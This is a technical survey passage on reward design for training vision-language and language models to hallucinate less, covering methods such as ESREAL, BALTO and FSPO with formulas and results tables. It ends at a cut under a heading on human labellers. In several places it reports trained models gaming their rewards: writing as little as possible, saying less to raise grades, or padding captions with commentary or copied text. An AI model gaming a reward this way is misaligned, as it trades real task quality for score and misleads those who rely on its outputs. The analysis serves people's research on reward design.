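Object lists require labelled images. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Semantic Reconstruction to Mitigate Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, avoid this with a method called ESREAL. An image generator, SDXL Turbo, draws a picture from the caption, and any hallucination in the caption should show up as a difference from the original. The generator draws four pictures per caption to average out chance. An object detector, Grounding DINO, then finds the region that matches each phrase, first in the drawn picture and then in the original. Three kinds of penalty follow, each for specific tokens:

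- **Objects.** If the detector finds the object in the drawn picture but not in the original, its token gets −1.
- **Attributes.** If the detector finds it in both, the token gets $(\text{sim}-1)/2$, where sim is the similarity of the two regions.
- **Relations.** For two objects that a word such as "left" connects, the method draws an arrow from one to the other in each picture. The word gets $(\cos-1)/2$, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows.

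Suppose a caption puts a fence to the left of a train when it is really on the right. The arrows then point in opposite directions, the cosine is −1, and the word "left" gets the full penalty of −1. The whole reward for token $a_t$ is

$$r_t=\alpha\,(p_{\text{obj}}+p_{\text{att}}+p_{\text{rel}})+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{rec}}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The three $p$ terms are the penalties, $\alpha$ sets their weight, and the last term is a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The term $r_{\text{rec}}$ applies only at the final token and scores the similarity of the two complete pictures from 0 to 1.

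This last reward is essential because correct words also incur penalties. A caption always leaves out some details, and the image generator has to invent them. If the caption says "a dog", the generator may draw a spaniel where the photo has a terrier, and the correct word "dog" loses reward. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the word "train" gets −0.3 even though the detector found a train in the photo. The model could avoid all such penalties by naming nothing, and when the researchers removed $r_{\text{rec}}$, it did start to write as little as possible.

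The penalties themselves seem to work. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4V, a 2023 vision-language model, count the hallucinations in captions by InstructBLIP:

| Training reward | Hallucinations per caption | Of these, relations |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.42 | 1.05 |
| Full reward | 1.49 | 0.64 |
| Without the relation penalty | 2.21 | 1.28 |
| Whole-picture similarity only | 2.26 | 1.01 |

Nearly all of the improvement depended on the token penalties. The share of captions with a hallucinated object, as measured by CHAIR, fell from 64% to 43% for LLaVA, but only from 67% to 62% for mPLUG-Owl2. In Kim and colleagues' own figures, coverage fell slightly for LLaVA (from 45% to 42%) and InstructBLIP (from 36% to 34%) and did not change for mPLUG-Owl2, although they write that it improved.

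ESREAL also depends on three other models being right. If the generator fails to draw an object that the caption invented, the reward can't penalize that object, and if the detector overlooks a real object in the photo, a correct word gets −1. The relation penalty covers only positions, not actions such as "holding" or "chasing". In a test where GPT-4 inserted errors into captions, the reward scored the accurate version higher in 78% of pairs.

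### Training a classifier on labelled segments

A classifier can learn directly from human judgments. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2024) introduced the M-HalDetect dataset for this purpose. It contains 16,000 descriptions that InstructBLIP wrote for 4,000 photos. Annotators divided the sentences into segments and labelled each as accurate, inaccurate or analysis. "Analysis" covers interpretation that the image doesn't directly show, such as a remark about the vibrancy of urban life.

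Gunjal and colleagues then replaced InstructBLIP's output layer with one that predicts these labels. On new descriptions, the model distinguished inaccurate text from the rest with an accuracy of 79.2% for sentences and 83.9% for segments. But the segment version couldn't score fresh output from a policy, because it predicted a label at the last token of each segment and the test had supplied segment boundaries drawn by people. Gunjal and colleagues hadn't trained a model to find those boundaries. The sentence version didn't need one, since text can be split into sentences automatically.

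The two-class classifier counted analysis as accurate and tended to give it very high scores, perhaps because analysis is easier to recognize as harmless than a factual description. Used as a reward, it would have favoured captions full of analysis. Gunjal and colleagues therefore used a three-class version, which detects inaccurate sentences about as well. They used its scores to choose among 64 descriptions that InstructBLIP wrote for each image, not for reinforcement learning. Human raters judged 87% of the descriptive text truthful in the best-scoring descriptions, 71% in InstructBLIP's ordinary output, and 53% in the worst-scoring descriptions. This is good evidence that the classifier ranks descriptions correctly, although it comes from only 50 images.

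*Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) works around the boundary problem by cutting captions at punctuation marks and conjunctions, then using a grammar parser to confirm that each cut separates two units of meaning. The captioning model itself then labels each phrase. It may answer "Yes" only if all the objects, quantities, spatial relations and attributes match the image. These labels train a reward model without any human work. But a model that mistakes a terrier for a spaniel when writing a caption will probably make the same mistake when checking it, so the reward model learns to accept the error.

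### Measuring image–text similarity

CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI, turns images and texts into vectors so that an image and its caption point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between the vectors is a quick measure of visual relevance that needs no labels or reference caption. The cosine is low for "Dogs descend from wolves" if the photo shows a car, but probably not if the photo shows a dog, because CLIP measures resemblance, not whether the image confirms the statement. For the same reason, a caption with nine correct details and one invented one still closely resembles the image. The score also doesn't show which word is wrong.

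Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Image Captioning Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, therefore added a second score from a small classifier on top of CLIP, which estimates the probability that a caption contains no hallucination. They used the sum of the two as a reward to adjust the captioning model separately for each test image:

| Reward | Hallucinated objects, InstructBLIP | Hallucinated objects, LLaVA |
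|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| Similarity only | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| Similarity and classifier | 6.5% | 6.7% |

Similarity alone achieved most of the reduction for InstructBLIP but less than half of it for LLaVA. Zhao and colleagues also tested the classifier by itself. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors found, was 86.5% for objects, 80.7% for attributes and 75.5% for relations. Another language model wrote the false captions for this test, and such errors are easier to detect than natural ones, as a benchmark described below shows.

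Similarity can also score single sentences. Deria, Dukre and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment*, use it to train a model that chooses among candidate sentences while a caption is being written. With $\delta$ for the similarity and $\tau$ for a threshold, their published reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}\delta & \text{if }\delta\ge\tau\\ \tau-\delta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

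They describe the second line as a negative penalty, but as printed it is positive and rewards irrelevance. With a threshold of 0.25, a sentence with a similarity of 0.24 earns 0.01, while a much less relevant one with a similarity of 0.05 earns 0.20. The line is probably a misprint of $\delta-\tau$, so anyone who reuses the formula should check the sign. Even with the right sign, training on similarity can lead to broken captions, which a later section covers.

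### Asking a vision-language judge

Most scorers from 2026 show the image and the text to a strong vision-language model and ask what is wrong. The model can consider attributes, relations and text in the image, and is not limited to a fixed list of objects. How well it judges depends largely on what it has to return.

The simplest method is to ask a judge to grade the whole caption. *VCap* (2026) asks for whole numbers from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality, with a reference caption as an aid. A judging prompt in *RubiCap* (2026) also asks for a hallucination score. It treats claims that are plausible but impossible to verify from the image as mild hallucinations, worth 2 to 4 points out of 10, and multiplies these points by 1.5, so one such claim can take 3 to 6 points off a total that cannot exceed 10. This is a severe penalty for claims that may be true. M-HalDetect's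 two-way classifier, by contrast, gave such claims high scores. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) found that models could raise whole-caption grades by saying less, which makes these grades weaker as rewards.

A reward on spans requires the judge to mark the errors in place. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), an entry in a competition on this task, prompts the judge to copy the response exactly and tag every hallucinated span. Each tag gives the type of error, such as a wrong count or misread text, and how likely three human annotators would be to agree. In *SpanCalib-VLM*, Abebe and Moslem (2026) combined two models for the same competition. The overlap between the models' spans and the human ones, as a share of all the text that either had marked, averaged 0.39. That average includes error-free responses, where the overlap was 0.91, so the overlap on responses with errors must be below 0.39. The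 correlation between the models' confidence and human agreement was 0.41.

Long captions are harder still. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people correct captions of about 200 words that Gemini 3 Pro had written for photos, charts, posters, film frames and screenshots. Models had to find the errors by marking the words that people had changed. Qwen3.5-397B did best, with an F1 score of 0.13. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.07. Newer models have since come out and may do better.

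Wang, Zhang and colleagues also made a second version, in which one model inserted errors into the corrected captions and another removed those that it could spot without seeing the image. On this version the best score was 0.66. The share of errors that Qwen3.5-397B found differs for every type:

| Type of error | Natural errors found | Inserted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Object category | 22% | 65% |
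| Number | 26% | 65% |
| Colour | 22% | 79% |
| Spatial relation | 14% | 69% |
| Text in the image | 38% | 89% |

Natural errors are often things that models expect to be there. One caption mentioned the Safari icon in the dock of a Mac screen, where it usually is, and most of the models didn't notice that it was missing. A scorer that does well on inserted errors may therefore do poorly on a policy's real output. This caveat applies to the 78% for ESREAL and to Zhao and colleagues' classifier. Inserted errors are still useful for choosing between judges, because the models' rankings on inserted and natural errors were very similar.

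Some methods split a long caption into claims and check each one, rather than searching the whole caption for errors. *OmniHallu* (2026) does this for video and audio as well as images, with verifiers adapted to each medium. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) uses the method as a training reward. Its score is the share of all claims that a vision-language model confirms from the image and that are also "pointable", meaning that they refer to something a person could point to in the image.

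Under the pointability condition, a caption can earn credit for "The left stone is tall and narrow" but not for "The composition conveys harmony." Training with the full reward raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on DCScore, which measures correctness and completeness, from 43.3 to 52.0. Training without the pointability condition lowered it to 39.2, because the model learned to fill its captions with commentary. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the condition also denies credit to reasonable inferences, such as concluding from wet streets and open umbrellas that it is raining.

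ClaimDiff-RL gives the judge a second caption of the same image to compare. The judge lists the differences between the two, checks each against the image, and records the type and severity of any error on either side. In one version of the reward, only the policy's own errors count:

$$R=1-\frac{E}{W_{\max}D}$$

Here $D$ is the number of differences, $E$ is the sum of the policy's errors weighted by severity, and $W_{\max}$ is the largest weight. The default weights are 1, 1.25 and 1.6. If there are four differences and the policy makes one minor error and one severe error, the reward is $1-2.6/6.4$, or about 0.59.

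The differences between the two captions show the judge where to look for errors. When ClaimDiff-RL's evaluation left out the second caption, the same judge found 0.97 hallucinations per caption instead of 1.52. But if both captions contain the same error, there is no difference to check. This is a real risk because Gemini 3 Pro wrote both the comparison captions and the captions from which the policy first learned, and it also served as the judge.

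Three experts checked about 300 of Gemini's verdicts on hallucinations and missing facts and agreed with 87% of them. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.13 on DetailVerifyBench, because the experts examined only the verdicts Gemini had given, not the errors it had overlooked, and Gemini didn't have to identify the exact words. When GPT-5.2 judged the captions instead, the rank correlation between its counts per caption and Gemini's was 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for missing facts. The judges' averages over many captions may therefore be reliable, but a single caption's reward depends heavily on the choice of judge.

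### Combining correctness and visual relevance

Once each fragment has a score for correctness, $c$, and one for visual relevance, $v$, the simplest combination is a weighted sum:

$$r=w_1c+w_2v$$

Let both scores be +1 or −1, with $w_1=0.6$ and $w_2=0.4$. A three-fragment caption for the ski photo then earns:

| Fragment | Correctness | Visual relevance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog is standing near the skier. | +1 | +1 | 1.0 |
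| Dogs descend from wolves. | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| The skier is holding a snowboard. | −1 | −1 | −1.0 |

The statement about the resort's opening year, which the sign supports but which is false, would earn −0.2.

A reward of 0.2 for the wolves looks harmless, but it adds up. Ten such sentences earn 2.0, as much as two correct descriptions of the photo, and a model can produce them for any picture of a dog with hardly any risk of error. The table compares the sum over all fragments with the mean, and with the share of fragments that are both correct and visible, which is close to Ye and colleagues' rule:

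| Caption | Sum | Mean | Share correct and visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct visible fragment | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two correct visible fragments | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten true but unseen fragments | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| The three-fragment caption | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| The same with ten true but unseen fragments added | 2.2 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

With the mean, padding a good caption no longer raises the reward. But padding still dilutes errors, as it does with the share of supported claims, and it more than doubles the mean of the flawed three-fragment caption. The share of correct and visible fragments falls in this case, as it should. Like precision, both the mean and this share also need a reward for coverage.

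Changing the weights doesn't fully solve the problem. A true but unseen fragment earns $w_1-w_2$, and a false one that the image supports earns $w_2-w_1$. If one reward is negative, the other is positive, and with equal weights both are zero. Penalizing both requires a rule that isn't a weighted sum, such as a condition that a fragment must meet before it can earn anything.

Rewards for visual question answering involve the same choice for whole responses. *MIRL* (2026) rewards image descriptions with a weighted sum. By default, a correct final answer has a weight of 0.9 and a measure of how much the description depends on the image has a weight of 0.1, so a response with a wrong answer can still receive 0.1. *GRIT* (2026) rewards the model for how strongly its attention focuses on the image, but only when its answer is correct.

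Whether to reward only what the image shows depends on the task. If a user asks what breed the dog in a photo is and what people bred it for, the photo doesn't show the second half of a good answer, so a strict visibility condition would give that half no reward. For such questions, it is reasonable to reward true statements that go beyond the image, provided something else keeps the response on topic. For plain captions, the visibility condition is safer.

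Weights are also misleading when the two scores vary by different amounts. For example, if correctness is +1 or −1 and visual relevance is a CLIP similarity between 0.20 and 0.30, then with the weights above, correctness can change a fragment's reward by 1.2, but visual relevance can change it by only 0.04, despite its 40% weight. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) deals with this by rescaling its visual score and the rest of its reward separately across each training batch before adding them. Ye and colleagues rescale each of their scores across the captions sampled for the same image. When they instead added the raw scores before rescaling, training lowered DCScore from 43.3 to 38.0.

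## Turning fragment scores into training updates

A scorer judges sentences, claims or spans, but training changes the probabilities of single tokens, so the reward's designer must decide how a fragment's score should affect the tokens in and around it. The simplest choice is to combine all the fragment scores into one score for the response, as most of the text rewards described so far do. The alternative is to apply each score separately to the text it concerns.

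### Paying each reward at the end of its segment

The second approach goes back to Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained T5-large, a small language model from Google, to answer questions from supplied passages. People marked three kinds of error in its answers, and a separate reward model learned to predict each kind:

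- irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text, scored +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence between commas or semicolons;
- facts that are wrong or that the passages don't support, scored +1 or −1 for each sentence;
- missing information, scored with one number for the whole answer.

They chose these units because annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed fairly well on which sentences contained one. Each reward arrives at the last token of its segment:

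$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

$R_k$ is one of the $K=3$ reward models, $L_k$ is the number of segments it scores, and $T_j^k$ is the last token of segment $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, and $w_k$ is the weight of reward model $k$. The last term is the KL penalty. The default weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

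One of their examples shows how PPO uses these rewards. Asked whether water boils quicker at high altitudes, the model answers with a false sentence, that it takes longer, and then a true one, that water boils at a lower temperature there. The false sentence earns 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for facts, a total of −0.2. The true one earns 0.8, and the answer earns another 0.3 for completeness, bringing the total to 0.9. Suppose the value network predicted a reward of 1.9, for two correct sentences and a complete answer. Ignoring the discount and the KL penalty, every token up to the mistake then gets an advantage of 0.9 − 1.9 = −1.0. If the network's prediction drops after the mistake to match the remaining reward, all later tokens get an advantage of 0.

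A single reward of 0.9 after the last token would produce the same advantages if the value network were perfect. Value networks are imperfect in practice, and early rewards make future reward easier to predict, because the penalty for an error no longer counts towards the tokens after it.

Wu and colleagues tested this effect most cleanly on toxic language. They trained GPT-2 with rewards from a toxicity detector, given either once for the finished text or after each sentence, based on the change in toxicity since the previous one. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the two methods differ only in when the reward is given. The highest toxicity among four sampled texts averaged 0.19 before training, 0.13 with the single reward and 0.08 with the sentence rewards. The sentence rewards also kept the texts more fluent.

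For question answering, they compared the three reward models with one reward model trained on people's overall preferences. Annotators preferred the three-model version's answers in 30.5% of cases and the single-model version's in 24.5%, with the rest tied. The two versions differ in their labels as well as in where the reward is placed, so this comparison is weaker evidence about credit assignment.

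The weights had a strong effect on the answers. Wu and colleagues varied only the weight for relevance:

| Relevance weight | Length compared with default | Relevant parts | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 64% | 76% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 (default) | 1.00 | 51% | 82% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 43% | 86% | 0.24 |

These scores came from the reward models the policy was trained on, so they may overstate the real changes. Lowering the weight for relevance made answers more factual, probably because copying from the passages is a safe way to be correct. With the relevance model removed completely, answers became 76% longer and consisted largely of copied text. Without the factuality model, the policy answered more directly and ignored the passages, and the share of sentences without factual errors fell from 83% to 64%.

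### Paying for each claim

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, apply the same idea to claims. In their method, RLFH, the policy acts as its own verifier. It splits its answer into claims, compares each with Wikipedia passages, and puts it into one of five classes: correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, or wrong. It also rates how informative each claim is, from 1 to 5. The truth reward for a claim is

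$$r_{\text{truth}}=\alpha\,f(k_{\text{truth}})\,|g(k_{\text{info}})|$$

where $k_{\text{truth}}$ and $k_{\text{info}}$ are the two labels, $f$ is positive for correct claims and negative for false or unverifiable ones, and $g$ turns the informativeness rating into a number. An error in an important claim therefore costs more than one in a trivial claim. A text-matching program finds the claim in the answer, and the reward goes to the token where the claim ends.

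Each sentence also receives a second reward, for informativeness, which grows with the logarithm of its claims' combined ratings, so adding claims to a sentence has diminishing returns. In contrast, every additional correct claim adds its full truth reward, which could favour long answers.

RLFH reduced errors in biographies without making them longer. For Llama-3.1-8B, errors per biography fell from 12.5 to 11.0 while correct facts stayed at about 17. For Qwen2.5-7B, errors fell from 23.1 to 15.5, but correct facts also fell, from 20.9 to 17.5, and the share of requests that the model answered dropped from 73% to 59%. On the same Llama model, 56% of the facts in biographies were correct with RLFH, compared with 51% with FactTune's DPO. But the two methods differ in too many ways to tell how much the placement of rewards contributed.

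### Changing the sign of a shared advantage

GRPO has no value network to trace a low score to its cause, so the fragment scores have to change the advantages directly. Li and Ng's FSPO method does this for reasoning models. It splits the reasoning into sentences, and a small verifier compares each one with Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The response's reward is the average sentence score, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

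GRPO turns this reward into one advantage $A_i$ for the response. FSPO then reverses its sign for any sentence whose verdict disagrees with it, which amounts to

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\begin{cases}|A_i| & \text{if the sentence is supported}\\ -|A_i| & \text{if it is contradicted}\\ A_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In a group of four responses with advantages of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, a contradicted sentence in the best response gets −1.4, where plain GRPO would have rewarded it. A supported sentence in the worst response gets +1.4, and every sentence in the two average responses still gets 0. Li and Ng argue that FSPO always provides a signal when the reasoning contains a supported or contradicted sentence, but under their formula it does so only when the response's reward differs from the group average. The size of the penalty for a false sentence also depends on how far that reward is from the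 average, not on the sentence itself.

After FSPO training on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, up from 38%. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 36% to 76%. Much of this gain probably comes from reinforcement learning in general, so a comparison with GRPO on the same data is more relevant. FSPO scored higher than GRPO on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA throughout training, whether or not GRPO's reward included the sentence scores, although HaluEval-QA only requires the model to pick the correct one of two answers. Responses were about as long as with GRPO.

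### Balancing the credit within a response

BALTO, which labels individual tokens, drops the response-level advantage. Li and colleagues designed it after a pilot study in which Qwen3-8B answered each financial question eight times. Hallucinated tokens made up a median of only 1.87% of a response, yet 94.7% of the groups of eight contained at least one response with a hallucination. Groups in which most responses had one accounted for 77% of all hallucinations. An all-or-nothing reward works badly here because it treats a response with one wrong figure like one that is wrong throughout, and if all eight responses fail, GRPO gets no training signal from the question.

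BALTO's verifier gives each token one of three labels. Tokens that make a claim false are hallucinated, tokens in supported claims are faithful, and all others are neutral. If two claims overlap, the hallucinated label takes priority. With $N^-$ hallucinated and $N^+$ faithful tokens in the response, the advantage of a token is

$$A_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if it is hallucinated}\\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it is faithful}\\ 0 & \text{if it is neutral}\end{cases}$$

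Consider a response of 100 tokens, of which 3 are false, 30 belong to correct facts and 67 are neutral. The table compares BALTO with an advantage of −1 for the whole response:

| Tokens | Number | Response-level advantage | BALTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct factual | 30 | −1 | +0.1 |
| Neutral | 67 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum over all tokens | 100 | −100 | 0 |

The response-level penalty lowers the probability of 97 tokens that were not at fault. BALTO lowers the probability of the three false tokens and raises that of the thirty correct ones by the same total amount.

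A response without errors gets no update, so training doesn't reward the model for adding safe facts to it. If a response contains errors but no correct facts, only the penalty applies. BALTO also doesn't compare responses with each other, so the model can learn from a question even if all eight responses contain errors.

Li and colleagues describe the advantages as lying between −1 and 1, but this assumes that false tokens are a minority. With 20 false tokens and 5 correct ones, each correct token would get an advantage of +4, so a cap seems sensible. The method also divides the update by the number of factual tokens in the response, counting both correct and false ones. Three false tokens therefore get about a ninth as much correction next to 300 correct tokens as they would next to 30.

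Li and colleagues tested BALTO on three sets of questions with supplied documents: ConFiQA, whose documents deliberately contradict real-world facts, RAGTruth, which covers several kinds of task, and the financial questions of FinLLM-Eval. The first number in each cell is the percentage of responses without a hallucination. The second is the percentage with at least as many claims as the untrained model's response to the same question. All figures are for Qwen3-8B:

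| Training | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 / – | 40.4 / – | 34.6 / – |
| GRPO, 1 if nothing is hallucinated | 92.8 / 93.5 | 89.8 / 55.6 | 90.2 / 39.1 |
| GRPO, share of claims supported | 94.5 / 95.2 | 92.0 / 73.8 | 91.7 / 51.1 |
| FSPO | 94.8 / 97.3 | 73.1 / 84.9 | 59.4 / 82.0 |
| BALTO | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |

BALTO has the highest share of faithful responses on all three, and the highest product of the two numbers, which Li and colleagues call the Q-Score. But its Q-Score lead over the better response-level reward is fairly small, at 2.1 points on RAGTruth and 6.7 on FinLLM-Eval. Replacing the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims gained 18.0 and 11.6 points on those two datasets, and required no token labels. A builder with limited time should therefore improve the response-level score first.

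Chen, Asai and colleagues found the opposite ranking of the two response-level scores. However, their all-or-nothing reward penalized only contradictions, so responses could earn it more easily.

FSPO gives every supported sentence the full positive advantage, no matter how many there are. Its results here are consistent with that formula, since it kept the most claims but removed far fewer errors than BALTO on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval.

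The model that labelled the tokens for training also judged the faithfulness of the final responses, which may favour the trained models. Two other checks didn't use that model. On ConFiQA, a simple comparison with the reference answers gave accuracies of 80% for BALTO, 74% for the better GRPO version and 71% for the untrained model. A different judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, compared BALTO's responses with those of the three other reinforcement learning methods, for two model sizes on two datasets. The other method won fewer than half of the comparisons in 11 of the 12 cases, though the judge could also declare a tie.

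Results on the smaller Qwen3-4B show the method's limits. On FinLLM-Eval, BALTO raised the model's share of faithful responses from 57% to 89%, but only 42% of responses kept as many claims as before. The untrained model's informativeness is 100% by definition, so its Q-Score was 57. After training with BALTO, the Q-Score fell to 37. The responses did lose content, though the informativeness measure is harsh because it counts a response with even one fewer claim as a complete failure.

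### Testing the positive term and the size of the penalty

The following results, again for Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval, show which parts of the formula matter:

| Version | Faithful | As many claims | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| No positive advantage | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Half the positive advantage | 87.5 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| Double the positive advantage | 90.2 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
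| Fixed advantage of +0.3 | 40.6 | 62.4 | 25.3 |
| Fixed advantage of +1 | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |
| Penalty on whole false claims | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |

Removing the positive term made responses less faithful and reduced the number of claims they contained. One possible reason is that lowering the probability of a false token raises the probability of other tokens, which may also be false. If the model becomes less likely to write "11.4%", it may write "11.5%" instead unless something else makes the correct figure more likely.

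Fixed positive advantages failed in the opposite way. In the 100-token example, +0.3 for each correct token adds up to +9, against −3 for the errors, so the update mostly teaches the model to state more facts. Training this way raised the share of faithful responses by only six points. These versions use fixed rewards for true claims, as RLFH does, but omit its value network and its separate reward for informativeness, so they don't test RLFH directly.

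Penalizing the whole false claim lowered Q-Score by 15 points. If the three false tokens sit in claims totaling twelve tokens, this version also penalizes nine correct tokens, and the thirty faithful ones get +0.4 each to compensate. Accurate labels therefore matter. In a further test, wrongly penalizing correct tokens did more damage than missing some false ones.

Li and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, BALTO's updates vary less than those of response-level GRPO whenever $4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2]<T$, where $N^-$ is the number of hallucinated tokens and $T$ is the length of the response in tokens. Three hallucinated tokens in a 100-token response meet this condition, since $4 \times 3^2 = 36$ is less than 100. But if 2.77% of the tokens are hallucinated, the average in the pilot study, only responses of up to about 325 tokens meet it. The condition is sufficient but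 not necessary, so BALTO's updates could still vary less in longer responses.

### Redistributing one score without locating errors

Some methods have a single score for the whole response and try to spread it more sensibly over the tokens. *Video-FLAIR* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2026) does this for a model that reasons about images and videos. It multiplies the response's advantage by a weight for each token, and the weights average 1. Text that refers to objects, regions or times in the image or video gets a higher weight, while filler, repetitions of the question and hedges such as "maybe" get a lower one.

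This works as intended when the response has a positive advantage, because the update reinforces the observations more than the filler. But the weights can't be negative, so when the advantage is negative, the update suppresses correct observations more than filler because they carry the largest weights. A hallucination reward that borrows this scheme should therefore reverse the sign of the advantage for supported fragments in such responses, as FSPO does.

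Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, assign advantages to whole reasoning steps. They argue that a value network can't reliably estimate the value of a partial step, so tokens in the same step can get conflicting advantages. Their network therefore makes a prediction only at the end of each step, and all tokens in the step share the resulting advantage. Steps end where the policy is most uncertain about the next token. For factual text, sentence boundaries would be easier to use. The method has only a final reward, so it still depends on the value network to find the faulty step.

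Training with several rewards creates a further problem, since each may concern different tokens. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, find these tokens with the policy itself. For each reward, they run the finished response through the model twice, with and without the information that the verifier used, and measure how much the predicted probabilities change at each token. With $q_t$ for this change and $\bar q$ for its average over the response, the reward's advantage at token $t$ is multiplied by

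$$w_t=(1-\beta)+\beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}$$

where $\beta$ controls how unevenly the credit falls. In the answer about the Velmar Bridge, adding the encyclopedia entry to the prompt should change the prediction most at "1931", because the entry gives 1934. The factuality penalty would then fall mainly on the year, without a verifier that marks it.

Zhai and colleagues tested this on database queries, instruction following and calls to software tools, but not on hallucinations. On the first two, average accuracy was 0.7 to 1.6 points higher than when each reward's advantage was the same for every token. The same weights apply to positive and negative advantages, so a correct but relevant token in a penalized response has the same problem as in Video-FLAIR.

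### What denser rewards cost

Assigning scores to fragments adds little training time if the verifier has already found the errors. Wu and colleagues measured about 1% more training time with three reward models than with one. In BALTO, having the verifier output the exact false words as well as its verdicts made checking 3% slower and added an estimated 1% to the time for each training step.

Without such a verifier, one can estimate the credit by letting the model finish the text several times. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes a method of this kind called VinePPO. After a given prefix, the policy writes $K$ continuations, and their average reward estimates how good the prefix is:

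$$V(h_t)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\tau^{(k)})$$

Here $h_t$ is the text so far and $\tau^{(k)}$ is the response completed by continuation $k$. The computation grows with $K$ times the number of places where one generates continuations. Four continuations at every token of a 300-token answer would mean 1,200 additional texts.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, examined whether this pays off, in a study with 1,668 training runs on mathematics problems. They cut each solution at five points, sampled four continuations from each, and credited every segment with the change in the estimated chance of a correct answer. The twenty continuations together were about as long as ten full solutions, so they took up 91% of all generated tokens. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the result depended on what the comparison held equal:

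| Held equal | Accuracy compared with plain GRPO |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |

For the same number of tokens, training made 584 updates with plain GRPO but only 50 with the dense reward. Using a single continuation per cut reduced the dense reward's deficit to 6.8 points with equal tokens and 2.2 with equal time. In a further study, Singh and colleagues gave four dense variants as much training time as plain GRPO, and all four scored lower, the closest two by 1.1 points.

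Choosing problems that the model was likely to solve about half the time improved results and left fewer groups with identical rewards. With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 0.8 and 1.7 points on two of six models, but plain GRPO with a better learning rate came within half a point of that accuracy.

The study also shows that promising updates are weak evidence that a reward improves accuracy. The dense reward's updates pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of the best update, yet giving the reward a high weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points compared with plain GRPO. Li and colleagues report that BALTO's updates are about a tenth as large as GRPO's and that BALTO reaches high faithfulness in fewer steps. Given the dense-reward result, the final scores after equal training time are better evidence for BALTO than either observation.

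These results concern small models and problems with checkable answers, where a program can compare the final answer with the solution with almost no compute. A long factual answer, by contrast, can't be scored until its claims have been checked, so verdicts on its fragments take almost no extra work. Estimating credit with continuations would be even less attractive for hallucinations, because every continuation would need its own fact check.

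A token-level reward should therefore be compared with a fast check of the whole response. Li and colleagues used the same claim-by-claim verifier for all the reinforcement learning methods they compared, so their results don't include the time a simpler check would save. In their runs, scoring took about 32% of each training step. A whole-response check two to four times as fast, like the one Chen, Asai and colleagues use, would shorten each step by 16 to 24%, and the response-level method could use that time for more updates.

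## Getting labels that can be trusted

A labeller, or verifier, can be a person or a program, and it can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm marks a true claim as false, so training makes a correct statement less likely. A miss lets a false claim through, so training may reinforce it. The verifier's precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and its recall is the share of false claims that it flags. These measures are different from the precision and coverage of the text it checks.

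### People

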